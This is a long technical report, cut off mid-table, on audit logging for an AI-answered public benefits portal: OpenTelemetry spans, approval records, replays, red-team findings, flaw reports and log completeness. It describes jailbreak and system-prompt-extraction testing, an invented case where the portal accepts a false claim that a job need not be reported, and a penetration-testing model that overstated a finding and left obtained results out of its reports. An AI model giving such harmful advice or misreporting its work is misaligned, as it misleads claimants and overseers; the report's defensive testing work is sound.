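Four spans have names that begin with "chat", OpenTelemetry's term for a call to a chat model. Only one of them records the call that produced the answer, so developers have to put the calls inside spans with more specific names. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of the agreed attributes and operations, includes chat, embeddings and retrieval but no guardrail operation. Microsoft has added a guardrail span to its own software and recommends placing it beneath the operation it protects, which would move the output guardrail in the tree beneath "answer writing".

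OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the attributes for each kind of span and specifies which ones software must include. The main ones for a portal are these:

| Attribute | What it records | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Kind of step, such as chat or retrieval | Required |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | Supplier of the model | Required for model calls |
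| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Conversation | Required when available |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | Model requested | Required when available |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | Model that responded | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.response.id` | Identifier of the model's response | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.request.temperature` | Setting for how much the output varies | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | Why the model stopped | Recommended |
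| `error.type` | Kind of failure, such as a timeout | Required if the step failed |
| `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text` | Text of the search | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | Documents retrieved | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Instructions to the model | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | Messages sent to the model | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | Text the model wrote | Opt-in |

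The opt-in rows hold the best evidence in the appeal case. Software that follows the conventions doesn't record them unless the operator turns them on, because their text is often sensitive and takes up a lot of space. On default settings, the benefits portal would have recorded which models it called on 3 March and how long each took, but not the words "three months" or the chunk they came from.

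An operator who wants the text can put it directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to settings such as testing. For live services with sensitive data, it recommends storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry has not yet settled how to write that reference, and its page still has a "TODO" there.

The switch for recording text is set to `NO_CONTENT` by default, according to *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026). Greptime gives the switch a slightly different name. It would be sensible to ask the portal a test question and check that the text arrives in the log.

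For each retrieved document, the conventions call for at least an identifier and a relevance score. These would not be enough to solve the appeal case, because the appeals page could keep the same identifier after the edit of 1 March, and both versions might then look alike in the trace. The operator also has to record either the hash or the full messages to the model, which contain the chunks.

Holloran notes that the span for a model call should cover any automatic retries, since a failed call followed by a successful one can otherwise look like a single fast call. For a guardrail, I would also give each attempt its own span beneath the main one, so that a reviewer could see that a check had timed out twice before it passed.

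OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also defines a standard event, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, for attaching a judgement to an answer. The event must include the evaluation's name, and it can include a score, a label such as "pass", an explanation, and an error if the evaluation failed to run. The label clarifies the score, since a 1 might mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another. The event is attached to the answer's span or, if that isn't possible, includes the response's identifier.

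The answer about appeals could have two of these events, named after criteria that GDS uses for GOV.UK Chat. An automatic check on 3 March might record "groundedness: pass", a reviewer in April might add "factual accuracy: fail", and both would be correct. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that OpenTelemetry only carries such results, and a separate tool or person must do the evaluation. The event has no field for the evaluator, so the operator should add one.

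All these names may still change. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported in June that the project had moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository. On 21 August, Wang found no official release there, and on 4 December Holloran found everything in it still marked "Development".

Each record should include the version of the OpenTelemetry semantic conventions it follows, because field names can change between versions and an audit trail may have to remain readable for years. In version 1.37, for example, `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system`. A search for the new name alone would miss older records, and the operator can't rename the field in them because nobody should edit an audit trail afterwards.

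### Recording who approved the release

OpenTelemetry's spans can show that release 41 wrote the answer, but not who allowed release 41 to go live. The design by Ojewale and colleagues is stronger here, since it also covers decisions. Every entry has the same core fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `event_id`, `timestamp` | Which event this is, and when it happened |
| `system`, `actor` | Where it happened, and who or what did it |
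| `event_type` | For example, an approval |
| `model_id`, `dataset_id`, `deployment_id` | The model, data and deployment concerned |
| `details` | Anything specific to this type of event |
| `prev_hash`, `curr_hash` | Links between entries that expose later changes |
| `sig` | An optional digital signature |

Three types of event record human decisions. An Approval authorises something, such as a new release. A RiskWaiver permits a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose. An Attestation is a statement by a named person, for instance that the evaluation is complete. Each records who is responsible, the reason or statement, what the decision applies to, any conditions, and references to supporting documents. Software writes a fourth type, ServingConfigChanged, when somebody changes the prompts, retrieval settings or switches of the live service.

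In the appeal case, a ServingConfigChanged event might show that an engineer had altered the index-updating program on 27 February. A RiskWaiver might show that a manager had let the change go live without the usual test, on condition that the team ran the test by 15 March. The reviewer would have both records, including the manager's reason, within minutes. These records would not prove that the change caused the stale chunk because, as the researchers note, a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes.

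An operator can add rules to the core fields. In one of the paper's examples, a profile for high-risk systems requires an Approval before any deployment is complete. Software could then detect a missing approval as a fault.

The design complements a trace but can't replace one, because it has no dedicated fields for chunks or citations. Its entries about individual requests can hold hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller logs elsewhere. If the portal writes the release identifier in both records, a reviewer can trace an answer back to the decisions behind it.

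The researchers have published a prototype as an open-source Python library called llm-audit-trail. Developers can attach it to a training script or a web service with a few lines of code. It adds each event as a new line in a text file. For a web service, it records the path of each request, hashes of the request and response, and the time taken. Managers enter their approvals, waivers and attestations through a command-line tool that prompts them for the required fields. The library has no ready-made component for document search, so a portal's developers would have to record the retrieved chunks through its general-purpose logger.

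The paper shows that such a library is feasible, but not how well it would work in a busy service. Its two main cases, a bank and a hospital system, are hypothetical. The researchers describe the overhead as modest but report no measurements, and they did not have auditors use the library in an investigation. They call for studies of how developers, auditors and regulators use such trails, and for field experiments on whether having one changes behaviour. The human entries are probably the weakest point, because software can record every configuration event automatically, while a waiver is recorded only if a manager enters it.

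### What can a replay show?

A reviewer with the full record may want to replay the answer by running the recorded inputs through the system again. If the operator has kept release 41 and index state 2207, most of the steps outside the models should give the same results. For example, the same software splits the same page into the same chunks, which the reviewer can confirm by comparing hashes.

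The model calls are less predictable because a language model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. A temperature of 0 reduces the variation but may not remove it. Some suppliers also accept a seed, a number that steers the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed as only "more likely to return same result".

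The supplier may also have changed or withdrawn the model. GOV.UK Chat faces this risk because GDS uses a model that Anthropic supplies and AWS hosts. If the version that responded on 3 March is no longer available, the reviewer can only try a successor. If the successor answers differently, the reviewer may learn more about it than about the original fault. Even under the same version name, the supplier may have changed the software around the model. An operator that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can avoid much of this problem by keeping the exact files.

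Despite these limits, replays can help explain an answer, especially in large numbers. In the appeal case, the reviewer could send the recorded prompt to the model 100 times with the old chunk and 100 times with the new one. If the model answered "three months" 99 times with the old chunk and never with the new one, that would be strong evidence that the old chunk caused the answer, even though no single run repeats what happened on 3 March.

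A replay that doesn't reproduce the fault is much weaker evidence. If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it in 20 independent replays is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The reviewer would need about 300 replays to raise the chance to 95%. An operator who tries a question a few times and gets a good answer has learned little about whether the user's complaint is true. The recorded answer is better evidence of what the user read.

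Each replay creates its own trace, which should be marked as a replay and include the identifier of the original answer. Otherwise the 200 runs in the appeal case would be counted in the statistics as 200 people asking about appeals.

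## How should red-team findings be recorded and linked to live use?

A replay starts from an answer a user has already received, whereas red-teamers look for weaknesses before users run into them. They may ask a portal thousands of questions in a week, and the portal will probably handle most of them correctly. The operator should log every question but open a finding only where there is a weakness to fix.

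An attempt is one try at making the portal break a rule, and it succeeds if the portal breaks it. A finding covers one weakness, so fifty successful attempts that exploit the same weakness belong to one finding. If a reviewer decides that a reported success was really a refusal, the attempt stays in the log but is not recorded as a finding.

### Why successes and findings need separate counts

In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe a platform on which a tester states a goal in ordinary language and an AI agent chooses and runs the attacks. All three work at Dreadnode, which developed the platform, so they have a commercial interest in its results. They say it cuts weeks of work to hours, but they did not run a controlled comparison with expert testers.

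The platform records each attack as a trace in OpenTelemetry's format, with the prompts, responses, scores and model names. Software then turns the traces into findings, grades the severity of each finding and links it to the full conversation.

In a case study from May 2026, researchers tried to make Meta's model Llama Scout produce harmful or biased text. They ran 674 attacks and reported a success rate of 85% (573 findings divided by 674 attacks). However, the model complied fully in only 401 attacks and partially in 20, and refused in the other 253. If each attack produced at most one finding, at least 152 findings were refusals, and the platform graded the same number of findings as low severity. Without those 152 findings, the success rate would be 62%.

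An "attack" here is also a series of tries, with the software adjusting its request in response to the model's replies. The 674 attacks took 7,727 tries, or more than 11 each. A success rate per attack will therefore look far worse than a success rate per try, so an operator who compares two releases has to use the same unit for both.

The same model, Kimi K2, generated the attacks and judged whether they had worked. The researchers acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, for example by counting a heavily qualified response as full compliance. A person can reclassify a finding as a jailbreak, a partial success, a refusal or an error, and the platform then recalculates its totals. An audit trail should also keep the old classification and totals, because a manager may have relied on them to approve a release.

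*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests two checks on automated results. One is the reproducibility rate, which measures how often testers can trigger a failure again in independent trials. The other is the false positive rate, which experts estimate by auditing a sample of the reported failures.

A reviewer should also compare each written finding with its evidence and check the log for successes missing from the findings. *Beyond Automation* (2026) examines how people use language models in penetration testing, which means trying to break into a computer system with its owner's permission. One model described a suspected fault in a password reset as an account takeover, although nobody had shown that the reset worked. In two other cases, the model's reports left out results it had already obtained, which came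 to light only when the tester asked it to check.

### What a finding should contain

In an invented example, a red-teamer asks the benefits portal on 12 May whether they have to report a new part-time job, and adds that an official told them not to bother. Claimants must report all work, according to the department's page. The portal normally gives this rule, but once it answers that they don't have to report the job, in line with what the supposed official told them. A claimant who followed that answer might have to repay money and face a penalty.

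The table shows the finding as it stands a month later, after two attempts at a fix.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and title | F-137: portal accepts a false claim that a claimant need not report a job |
| Tested release | bp-46/2931 |
| Evidence | Trace b21e (first failure, 12 May); test run T-88 (50 repeats, 13 May) |
| Policy broken | Output rule "advice to withhold information", rule list version 13 |
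| Success rate | 3 of 50 repeats (6%; 95% interval 2% to 16%) |
| Severity | Level 3: harmful answer, and many claimants are short of money |
| Owner | The lead developer for answer writing, by name |
| Mitigation | Release 47: new instruction to the answer-writing model. Release 48: clearer output rule (list version 14) |
| Retest | Release 47: 0 of 300 with the original wording, but 5 of 40 with one variant. Release 48: 0 of 300 with the original wording and 0 of 300 across 20 variants |
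| Closure decision | Closed on 12 June by the head of safety. Reason: retest passed. Reopen if the regression test fails |

The evidence field links to complete traces. Trace b21e shows that the answer-writing model received the right chunk and the output guardrail passed its draft, so both failed.

Success rate and severity should be recorded separately. A failure that occurs once in 200 runs may still be critical if it sends someone in danger to the wrong place. Dreadnode scores each finding from 0 to 1 for how completely the model complied in the recorded response, so a weakness could score 1.0 and almost never occur. The platform sets severity from this score and the type of goal, so an operator would have to add the effects on the portal's users.

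Dheekonda and colleagues list six parts of a finding: severity, score, evidence, details of the attack, tags for outside standards and a link to the trace. They leave out an owner, a mitigation, a retest and a closure decision. Their record is good evidence that something went wrong, but the operator needs the four missing fields to show what anybody did about it.

*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) uses a shorter record, with a title, a description that includes the evidence, a risk type, a severity and a suggested fix. A language model writes these records, and software discards any that lack a required field. I would not discard incomplete records in an audit trail, because a model can leave a field out of a sound finding. They should stay in a queue until a person completes or rejects them.

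Someone besides the owner should help decide whether to close a finding. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends clear responsibilities for designing, running and reviewing tests, with independent reviewers where possible. Zhou also recommends deciding in advance which results block a release. Otherwise, a team behind schedule may persuade itself that 2 failures in 50 are acceptable.

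A finding can be closed without being fixed. If the operator decides that a weakness is too minor or too expensive to fix, the closure should refer to a waiver with a named approver and an end date. A finding can also be closed as "could not reproduce", but the closure should then include the number of repeats.

### How many repeats does a finding need?

On 13 May, the red team repeats the question 50 times on the same release, and the portal gives the wrong advice 3 times. The observed rate is 6%, but with only 50 repeats, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 16%. This interval uses the Wilson method, which works well for small counts; the simplest textbook formula would put the lower limit below zero.

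*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 runs by AI penetration testers, concludes that single-run results are insufficient. It suggests that organisations run 100 trials and report the rate with a confidence interval.

The same study had an error-handling problem that portal operators could easily run into. Its software did not retry when the service behind Claude was overloaded, so Claude appeared to complete fewer runs than it could have. If 5 of the 50 repeats on the benefits portal had timed out, the red team would have had 45 usable results. Counting the timeouts as correct answers would make the portal look safer than it was.

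The repeats also have to be separate runs of the same system. If the portal reuses recent answers, 50 repeats may be one answer displayed 50 times. If the index changes halfway through, the first 25 repeats and the last 25 may test different guidance.

Release 47 goes live on 26 May with a new instruction that tells the model to rely on the guidance even if the user reports different advice. The red team repeats the question another 50 times and sees no failures, but this result is still compatible with a failure rate close to the original 6%. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 repeats is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% only when p reaches 5.8%.

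The comparison between the two releases is also weak. If the fix did nothing and the three failures were equally likely to fall anywhere in the 100 runs, all three would fall in the first 50 about 12% of the time.

The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean repeats, so it takes about 300 to bring the limit down to 1.0%, as with the replays of a 1% fault. The red team continues to 300 without a failure, so it can be fairly confident that the portal now fails on this question no more than about once in a hundred times.

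### Why the old question is not enough

The 300 repeats all use the same words, so they don't show that release 47 would resist the same false claim worded differently. A real user is very unlikely to type the red-teamer's exact sentence. In Dreadnode's case study, the success rate ranged from 75% to 100% depending on how the software disguised the request.

GOV.UK Chat's developers follow a related rule. GDS says they cannot make ad hoc fixes for particular queries, and every improvement has to work across the whole service. An instruction that mentioned only part-time jobs would break this rule. It might pass the retest and still leave claimants with wrong advice about savings or a new partner.

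In the invented case, the red team writes 20 variants. Some concern other changes that claimants must report, one is in Welsh, and one puts the false claim in an earlier message. Release 47 fails on this last variant in 5 of 40 repeats, so the developers reword the output rule to make the guardrail check for any answer agreeing that a claimant can withhold information, whatever the reason.

Release 48 then passes 15 repeats of each of the 20 variants. These 300 clean runs put the average failure rate across the variants below about 1%. The limit for each variant is much looser, because a single variant could fail up to 18% of the time and still pass 15 repeats by luck. A variant on which failure would be especially harmful needs its own 300 repeats. The red team should also keep some variants from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the prompt to pass only the questions they have seen.

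Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, say that organisations should track and prioritise issues, mitigate them, and verify that the fixes do not introduce new problems. Without this process, they argue, red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise". In the invented case, some claimants do not have to report certain small payments, and the stricter output rule might stop the portal from telling them so. The retest should therefore include questions where that is the correct answer, and count false refusals before and after the change.

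### Turning the finding into a regression test

Zhou divides red-teaming into exploration, in which testers look for failures, and consolidation, in which they turn some successful attacks into repeatable tests. These tests join a fixed suite that runs whenever the model, prompts or retrieval method changes, or after a major document update.

The regression test for F-137 contains the original question, the variants, any earlier messages and a definition of a pass. The test checks that the answer meets a constraint, in this case that it tells the claimant to report the job. A word-for-word comparison with an old answer would be useless because a correct answer can take many forms. An automatic grader can check most answers against the constraint, and a person should read any failure before the team acts on it.

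Running every test 300 times after every change would be expensive. If a portal makes four language model calls per question, repeating one test 300 times takes 1,200 calls, and a suite of 100 findings would take 120,000. Zhou suggests matching the amount of testing to the change, with a full suite and new red-teaming when the model supplier changes and a smaller selection of tests for a minor prompt edit. Twenty repeats would catch a return to the original 6% rate about 71% of the time. That may be enough for a small edit, provided the full test runs before a larger release.

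A portal's documents can change every day, and somebody might rewrite the page on reporting work without telling the portal's developers. Running the test suite only after "a major update" could miss such changes. It would be sensible to run a small part of the suite every night as well, which might also reveal a change that the model's supplier had not announced.

Zhou developed the framework partly from experience with an assistant for users of clinical research software but has not evaluated it across several organisations, so there is little evidence about how many real failures such a suite prevents. Such a suite can test only for known weaknesses, and Zhou points out that a fixed set of tests becomes less useful as attacks and users' habits change. GDS reports that the AI Security Institute and the testers in a separate IT security check both found GOV.UK Chat resilient overall, but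 said that nobody could guarantee that every jailbreak would fail.

### How shared identifiers lead to live traces

The red team has shown that the portal can give this wrong advice, so the next step is to check whether it has already done so in live use. If the finding and the live traces use the same identifiers, a reviewer can start searching within minutes.

The release identifier sets the period to search. The reviewer's list of changes shows that developers last edited the answer-writing prompt in release 44, so releases 44, 45 and 46 share the prompt that failed. If the operator has kept release 43, running the regression test on it enough times could show whether the weakness is older.

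The reviewer then narrows the search further by the chunk's hash. Trace b21e contains the hash of the "Report a change in your work" section, as do 2,100 live traces from the three releases. In most of these, users asked ordinary questions about the form. The reviewer next searches by meaning for users who say someone told them not to report a job. This leaves 70 traces, including 4 in which the portal agreed with that advice.

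Searching for the red-teamer's exact question would probably have found nothing, because claimants describe their own situation in their own words. Searching for answers that the guardrail had blocked would have missed all four, because the guardrail had passed them.

These four people were ordinary users, not attackers. They had apparently received bad advice from an employer or a friend, and the portal confirmed it. The reviewer adds an entry to each trace with the identifier F-137 and the label "harmful answer shown", then lists the four traces in the finding. The finding now records actual or possible harm to real people, which may justify faster action than the original test did.

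The search may still have missed people. A claimant might have mentioned the bad advice in an unusual way, or the portal might have retrieved another page about the same rule. The finding should therefore record the search, including its date, its method and the releases it covered, so that a later reviewer can repeat or widen it.

When a user complains about an answer, a reviewer can also check whether its release and chunks match an open finding before starting a new investigation. If there is no match, the complaint may lead to a new finding and then to a regression test, once someone has rewritten the question without the user's personal details. Reviewers can also add the identifiers of similar live attempts to an open finding about a jailbreak, so the operator can see whether the attack is spreading.

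### Recording reports from outsiders

Researchers and ordinary users also find weaknesses, but they have no access to the traces. They may email a cropped screenshot and write, "your chatbot told me something illegal." The operator then has to work out which answer they mean and whether it can happen again.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposes a standard flaw report. According to Longpre and Appel's summary in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, the report identifies the system, gives the relevant times, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policies it violates and includes tags to help the recipient set priorities. For flaws in a model's output, they also recommend stating how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts, such as "3 of 50", so a single screenshot would not be enough.

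Longpre, Zhu and colleagues then built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, after surveying 12 existing reporting systems, including forms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, public incident databases and the American cybersecurity agency CISA. *FLARE-AI* (2026) reports that the systems had between 7 and 53 fields, with between 4 and 20 required, and that only three allowed anonymous reports. Most asked for little more than the model's name, although developers said they also needed the version, the location and whether the person had used a website, an app or another company's product.

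The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and found a conflict between the people who send reports and the people who receive them. Senders wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to act. FLARE-AI therefore has six required fields:

- an identifier for the reporter
- the system
- the type of flaw
- a description
- the kinds of impact
- the time

The paper elsewhere calls contact details optional, so people apparently do not have to identify themselves in the first field. Those willing to give more detail can follow a longer path of up to 30 fields, where earlier answers determine which questions appear. For example, questions about attackers appear only if someone could deliberately misuse the flaw.

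One optional field is a session identifier, which the recipient can use to find the conversation in its logs. This may be the most useful field on the form for a portal's operator. An outsider cannot know that release bp-46/2931 produced an answer, but they can copy a reference number if the portal displays one beside the answer. The operator can then retrieve the trace and fill in the release, the chunks and the guardrail verdicts.

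FLARE-AI produces the report in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that software can read, and in JSON-LD, which also links the labels to shared definitions. An operator could import a report into its own findings system without retyping it. But the format does not guarantee precise content. The paper's sample report describes the prevalence of a flaw only as "uncommon", so a tester has no rate to compare with the result of a retest.

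The operator should record an imported report as an unverified claim until somebody has reproduced the failure or found it in a trace. If the weakness lies in the underlying model, the operator may want to send its own report to the supplier, because the same flaw could affect other organisations' portals. FLARE-AI is designed to prepare one report for several recipients.

The tool is currently a demonstration. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre wrote on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that it delivered reports to only a few organisations and that routing was not yet fully active. People can still download a report and send it themselves. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster decisions. They also note that it does not format reports for regulators, so an operator can't rely on it to meet a legal duty.

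FLARE-AI's check for child sexual abuse material is worth copying even in a simple web form. Users state whether their report involves such material before they can submit any evidence. If it does, the tool refuses the report and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. A portal's red team needs the same rule for its own findings.

### Why test traffic needs a label

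Like replays, red-team questions can distort a portal's statistics. A single unlabelled test of 300 repeats would have added about 11% to the 2,670 questions that GDS counted in GOV.UK Chat's app pilot. If the repeats had been jailbreak attempts, they would have added 59% to the total of 508 such attempts across both pilots.

Every test trace should carry a label with the test run, the tester and any related finding. Reports on usage, accuracy and blocked attacks should leave out these traces by default. The operator should be able to count them separately, since a sudden drop in their number might mean the regression tests have stopped running.

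The portal's server should label red-team questions as tests, based on the account or connection that sent them. If a special word in the question triggered the label, an attacker who learned the word could keep real attacks out of the statistics. The label also should not reach any of the language models. A model that could tell a test from a real question might answer it differently, and the result would then be weak evidence of what users receive.

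GOV.UK Chat has separate routes that could make it easier to label test questions. *Support GOV.UK Chat* explains that the phone app sends questions through a programming interface, while government departments test the service through a web interface. An operator with a similar arrangement could label everything from the web interface as a test. But some tests also have to go through the app, because the web interface would not reveal faults in how the app displays answers.

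The tool *govuk-chat-evaluation* instead gets its answers from a copy of the application on the developer's computer, which keeps large test runs away from the live service. But the copy may have different settings, so its results need a release identifier as much as the live traces do.

Test questions should pass through the same logging as live questions, whichever route they take, mainly because a reviewer can compare two traces only if they have the same fields. In the benefits case, the search for affected claimants depended on a chunk hash from a test trace. A spreadsheet of prompts and answers would not have contained that hash.

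Tests also show whether the log works. If the red team gets a forbidden answer and the trace has no verdict from the output guardrail, the operator has found a second weakness. Test traffic should also set off the usual alerts, to check that they work, with a visible label so the engineer on duty knows within seconds that it is a test.

Testers should not write their own log. They might forget the attempts that went nowhere, and without those the success rate is meaningless. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, a 2026 study in which an AI agent tried to extract a secret from other models, handles this well. The software that passes messages to the model under test writes every request and response to a database, with the time. The attacking agent learns whether it succeeded, but the software removes the secret from every response it returns to the agent. The agents also have written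 instructions not to open the database folder. On a real portal, access controls should enforce that rule.

### Should findings and live traces share one store?

An operator can keep live traces, test traces and findings in one database, or keep the findings in a separate store and link them to the traces by identifier. Both designs can support the search for the four claimants, but they can fail in different ways.

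| Issue | One shared store | Two linked stores |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | One query covers findings and traces | The reviewer has to join the results by identifier |
| Access | The operator sets permissions for each type of record | Each store can have its own list of users |
| Deletion | One system has to apply different time limits | A trace may expire while a finding still refers to it |
| Typical failure | One wrong permission exposes users' questions and working attacks together | A link breaks, or the two stores disagree about a finding's status |

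A small portal with a team of three may do well with one store for both kinds of record. For a large public service, two linked stores seem safer, mainly because different people need to see each kind. A red-teamer rarely needs to read claimants' questions about their debts, and an analyst who counts questions about housing doesn't need a collection of working attacks.

Longpre and colleagues warn that any central collection of flaws is a potential target, since an attacker could use it to find weaknesses nobody has fixed yet. Only the red team, the finding's owner and the person who decides on closure should therefore have access to the full text of a working attack. Other staff can see the title, severity, affected releases and status, which is enough to plan a release or answer a manager's question. An outside auditor may need to read some attacks in full, but could do so on the operator's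 own system without taking a copy.

The restriction should continue after the finding is closed, because a later release may bring the weakness back and another organisation's portal may still have it.

Test traces also contain the attacks, so having two stores is not enough to keep the attacks secret. The portal can record the same fields for every question but send the text of test questions to the restricted store, leaving a reference and a hash in the ordinary trace. When a reviewer links a live trace to a jailbreak finding, the software should restrict the live trace's text in the same way.

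Copies are easy to overlook. GDS analyses GOV.UK Chat's questions and answers in BigQuery, a Google data service separate from the chat's administrative website. Dreadnode's platform can export successful attack prompts as files, partly so that developers can train models to resist them. An operator with similar exports has to apply the same restrictions to each copy or leave the attack text out.

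## How can a reviewer know that the log is complete and unaltered?

The search for claimants affected by finding F-137 started from 2,100 live traces and ended with four people who had received bad advice. Both numbers depend on the log being complete and unaltered. If a crash had erased an hour of traces, or somebody had deleted one, the reviewer might have found only three of the four people.

A record can be unreliable in six ways, and no single safeguard deals with all of them. The examples in the table are invented.

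| How the record fails | Example | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Never created | The search service returns a chunk, and no component notes it | The component that grants access writes the record, and another component keeps its own record for comparison |
| Dropped by sampling | The tracing software keeps one trace in ten | No sampling of audit records |
| Lost in a crash | The database fails while its latest records are still in memory | Writing the record to disk before the answer goes out |
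| Deleted | An engineer removes an entry about a disabled guardrail | A hash chain, with a copy of its latest hash held outside |
| Altered | A manager changes the deadline in a recorded answer | A hash chain, with a copy of its latest hash held outside |
| Shown differently to different reviewers | The operator gives the auditor one version of the log and the ombudsman another | Outside witnesses who compare hashes |

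A log has integrity if nobody has changed or removed its entries since the portal wrote them. It is complete if it records everything it should. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that integrity does not establish completeness. Suppose there are two versions of the same month. In one, every answer passed the output guardrail. The other is the same except that the portal also displayed one unchecked answer and left no record of it. The portal's log is identical in both versions, including its hashes and signatures, so no check that reads only this log can tell them apart.

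A reviewer therefore needs a record from another source to confirm that every answer was checked. With only the portal's log, the reviewer can at most disprove that claim, by finding an entry for an unchecked answer.

### Records that were never created

In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers office workers' questions from their organisation's files, had a fault that could leave its audit log incomplete. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot's audit records include references to the files it accessed to produce an answer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes how users could have Copilot open and summarise some files without leaving those references in the log. The security researcher Zack Korman reported the fault, and Microsoft fixed it on 17 August 2025, reportedly without notifying customers.

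Accounts differ on what was missing. The incident database describes accesses with no log entry, while TonyRedmond (2025), in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, describes audit records that lacked data about the files. *Auditable Agents* (2026) separates these cases by calling an action "covered" if it appears in the log at all and "recoverable" if the entry has enough detail to reconstruct it. In either case, a search of the log for everyone who had opened a confidential file would have missed these accesses. Customers who never heard about the fault had no reason to distrust their older logs.

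A portal's designers should therefore have the component that grants access write the record. A file store can record which files it has handed over, whatever the assistant does with them afterwards. In a portal, the search index should log each chunk it releases, and the model gateway, the software that all calls to language models pass through, should log each prompt and reply. If the answer-writing code instead logs what it reads, any path through that code that skips the logging step leaves no record.

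Some designs for AI agents already work this way. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a separate component must sign every call that needs credentials, and it records each call as it signs or refuses it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) goes further and has each outside service sign its own receipt for the agent's request. A portal's operator has an easier job because it usually controls both the index and the gateway, but it also has to close other routes to the index, such as a developer's script that reads it directly.

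An independent record can reveal unsuspected omissions. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, whose logs come from the same software that runs the agent. They kept their own record of the messages between that software and the model. One widely used program, SWE-agent, accepts only one action per reply. When the model sent several, the program rejected the reply and requested another, but logged neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one of the models. The remaining entries were true and in order, so the logs looked complete. A portal that requests another answer from the model after an unusable draft could easily have the same gap.

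Zhao recommends comparing the log with an independent record in both directions. An event that appears only in the independent record is missing from the log, while one that appears only in the log may never have happened. Dai and colleagues tested this on logs in which they had removed, changed or invented one item. With rules fixed before the runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm on 84 unaltered logs.

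Many portals already have an outside record of their model calls, because the model's supplier counts them for billing. Suppose a portal's log shows 4,000 model calls, but the supplier's usage report shows 4,300. The operator then has 300 calls to explain. Some may be retries, and others may be answers the portal failed to log. Matching individual calls by their response identifiers is a better check, because totals can agree by accident.

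Records can go missing without misconduct. In one of Zhao's examples, an operator loses an hour of approval records while moving its storage. An email sent in that hour has no surviving approval record, but it may have been approved. Zhao would report the email as undecidable and the lost hour as a separate fault in record-keeping. A portal's reviewer should do the same with an answer whose guardrail verdict is missing.

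### Sampling, full buffers and crashes

An audit trail that keeps only a sample of traces can lose the record of harmful answers. If the benefits portal had kept one trace in ten at random, the chance of losing all four harmful answers in the F-137 case would have been 0.9⁴, or about 66%. GOV.UK Chat received roughly 300 questions a day in its first seven weeks in the app, so a service of that size would save little by sampling. A much larger portal could sample its performance data and still keep every audit record. The log should record any change in the sampling rate as a change to a safeguard.

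Records can also disappear without anyone choosing to drop them. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, points out that Open Policy Agent, a program that checks requests against an organisation's rules, holds its decision logs in memory and discards the oldest when space runs out. Shaw also cites the developers of a language-model gateway, whose first background logging queue silently lost data in live use. Queues like these fill up when traffic surges, which may be when someone is attacking the portal.

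A crash does similar damage because computers don't normally write data to disk straight away. The operating system or the database holds it in memory and confirms the write before the data reaches the disk, which is much faster. If the machine fails in between, the portal has already displayed an answer whose record is lost.

Shaw measured this loss in a service that decides whether AI agents may carry out actions. The test software sent 30 requests a second, each with its own identifier, and kept a list of the replies. Shaw then shut down or disturbed parts of the system and compared the list with the log. When the database confirmed records before they reached the disk, killing it lost seven decisions across five runs, at least one in each run. When the service waited until the record was on disk before replying, Shaw found no missing decisions in 70 runs, which covered 13 kinds of fault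 and a fault-free control.

Those 70 runs produced 125,112 decisions, but Shaw warns against counting each one as an independent test. Records are at risk mainly in the fraction of a second around a fault, and there were only five runs of each kind. Shaw built both the service and the checker, ran everything on one laptop, and did not test a power cut.

### What does it cost to wait for the disk?

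*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, August 2026) examines RuntimeGuard-AI, a research prototype, in a direct comparison. The prototype checks each request against a fixed rule, writes a record of the decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt includes a field for whether the record had reached the disk.

Beshane ran the prototype on an Apple M4 Pro computer with up to eight worker threads, parts of a program that handle requests at the same time. The main results are for four workers and prompts of 2,048 bytes, about a page of text. Each result is the median of 20 repetitions of 1,000 requests. Beshane randomly mixed these repetitions with those for the other conditions.

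| Treatment of the record | Requests per second | Median time | Time within which 99% finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record, rule check only | 1,717,597 | 0.001 ms | 0.003 ms |
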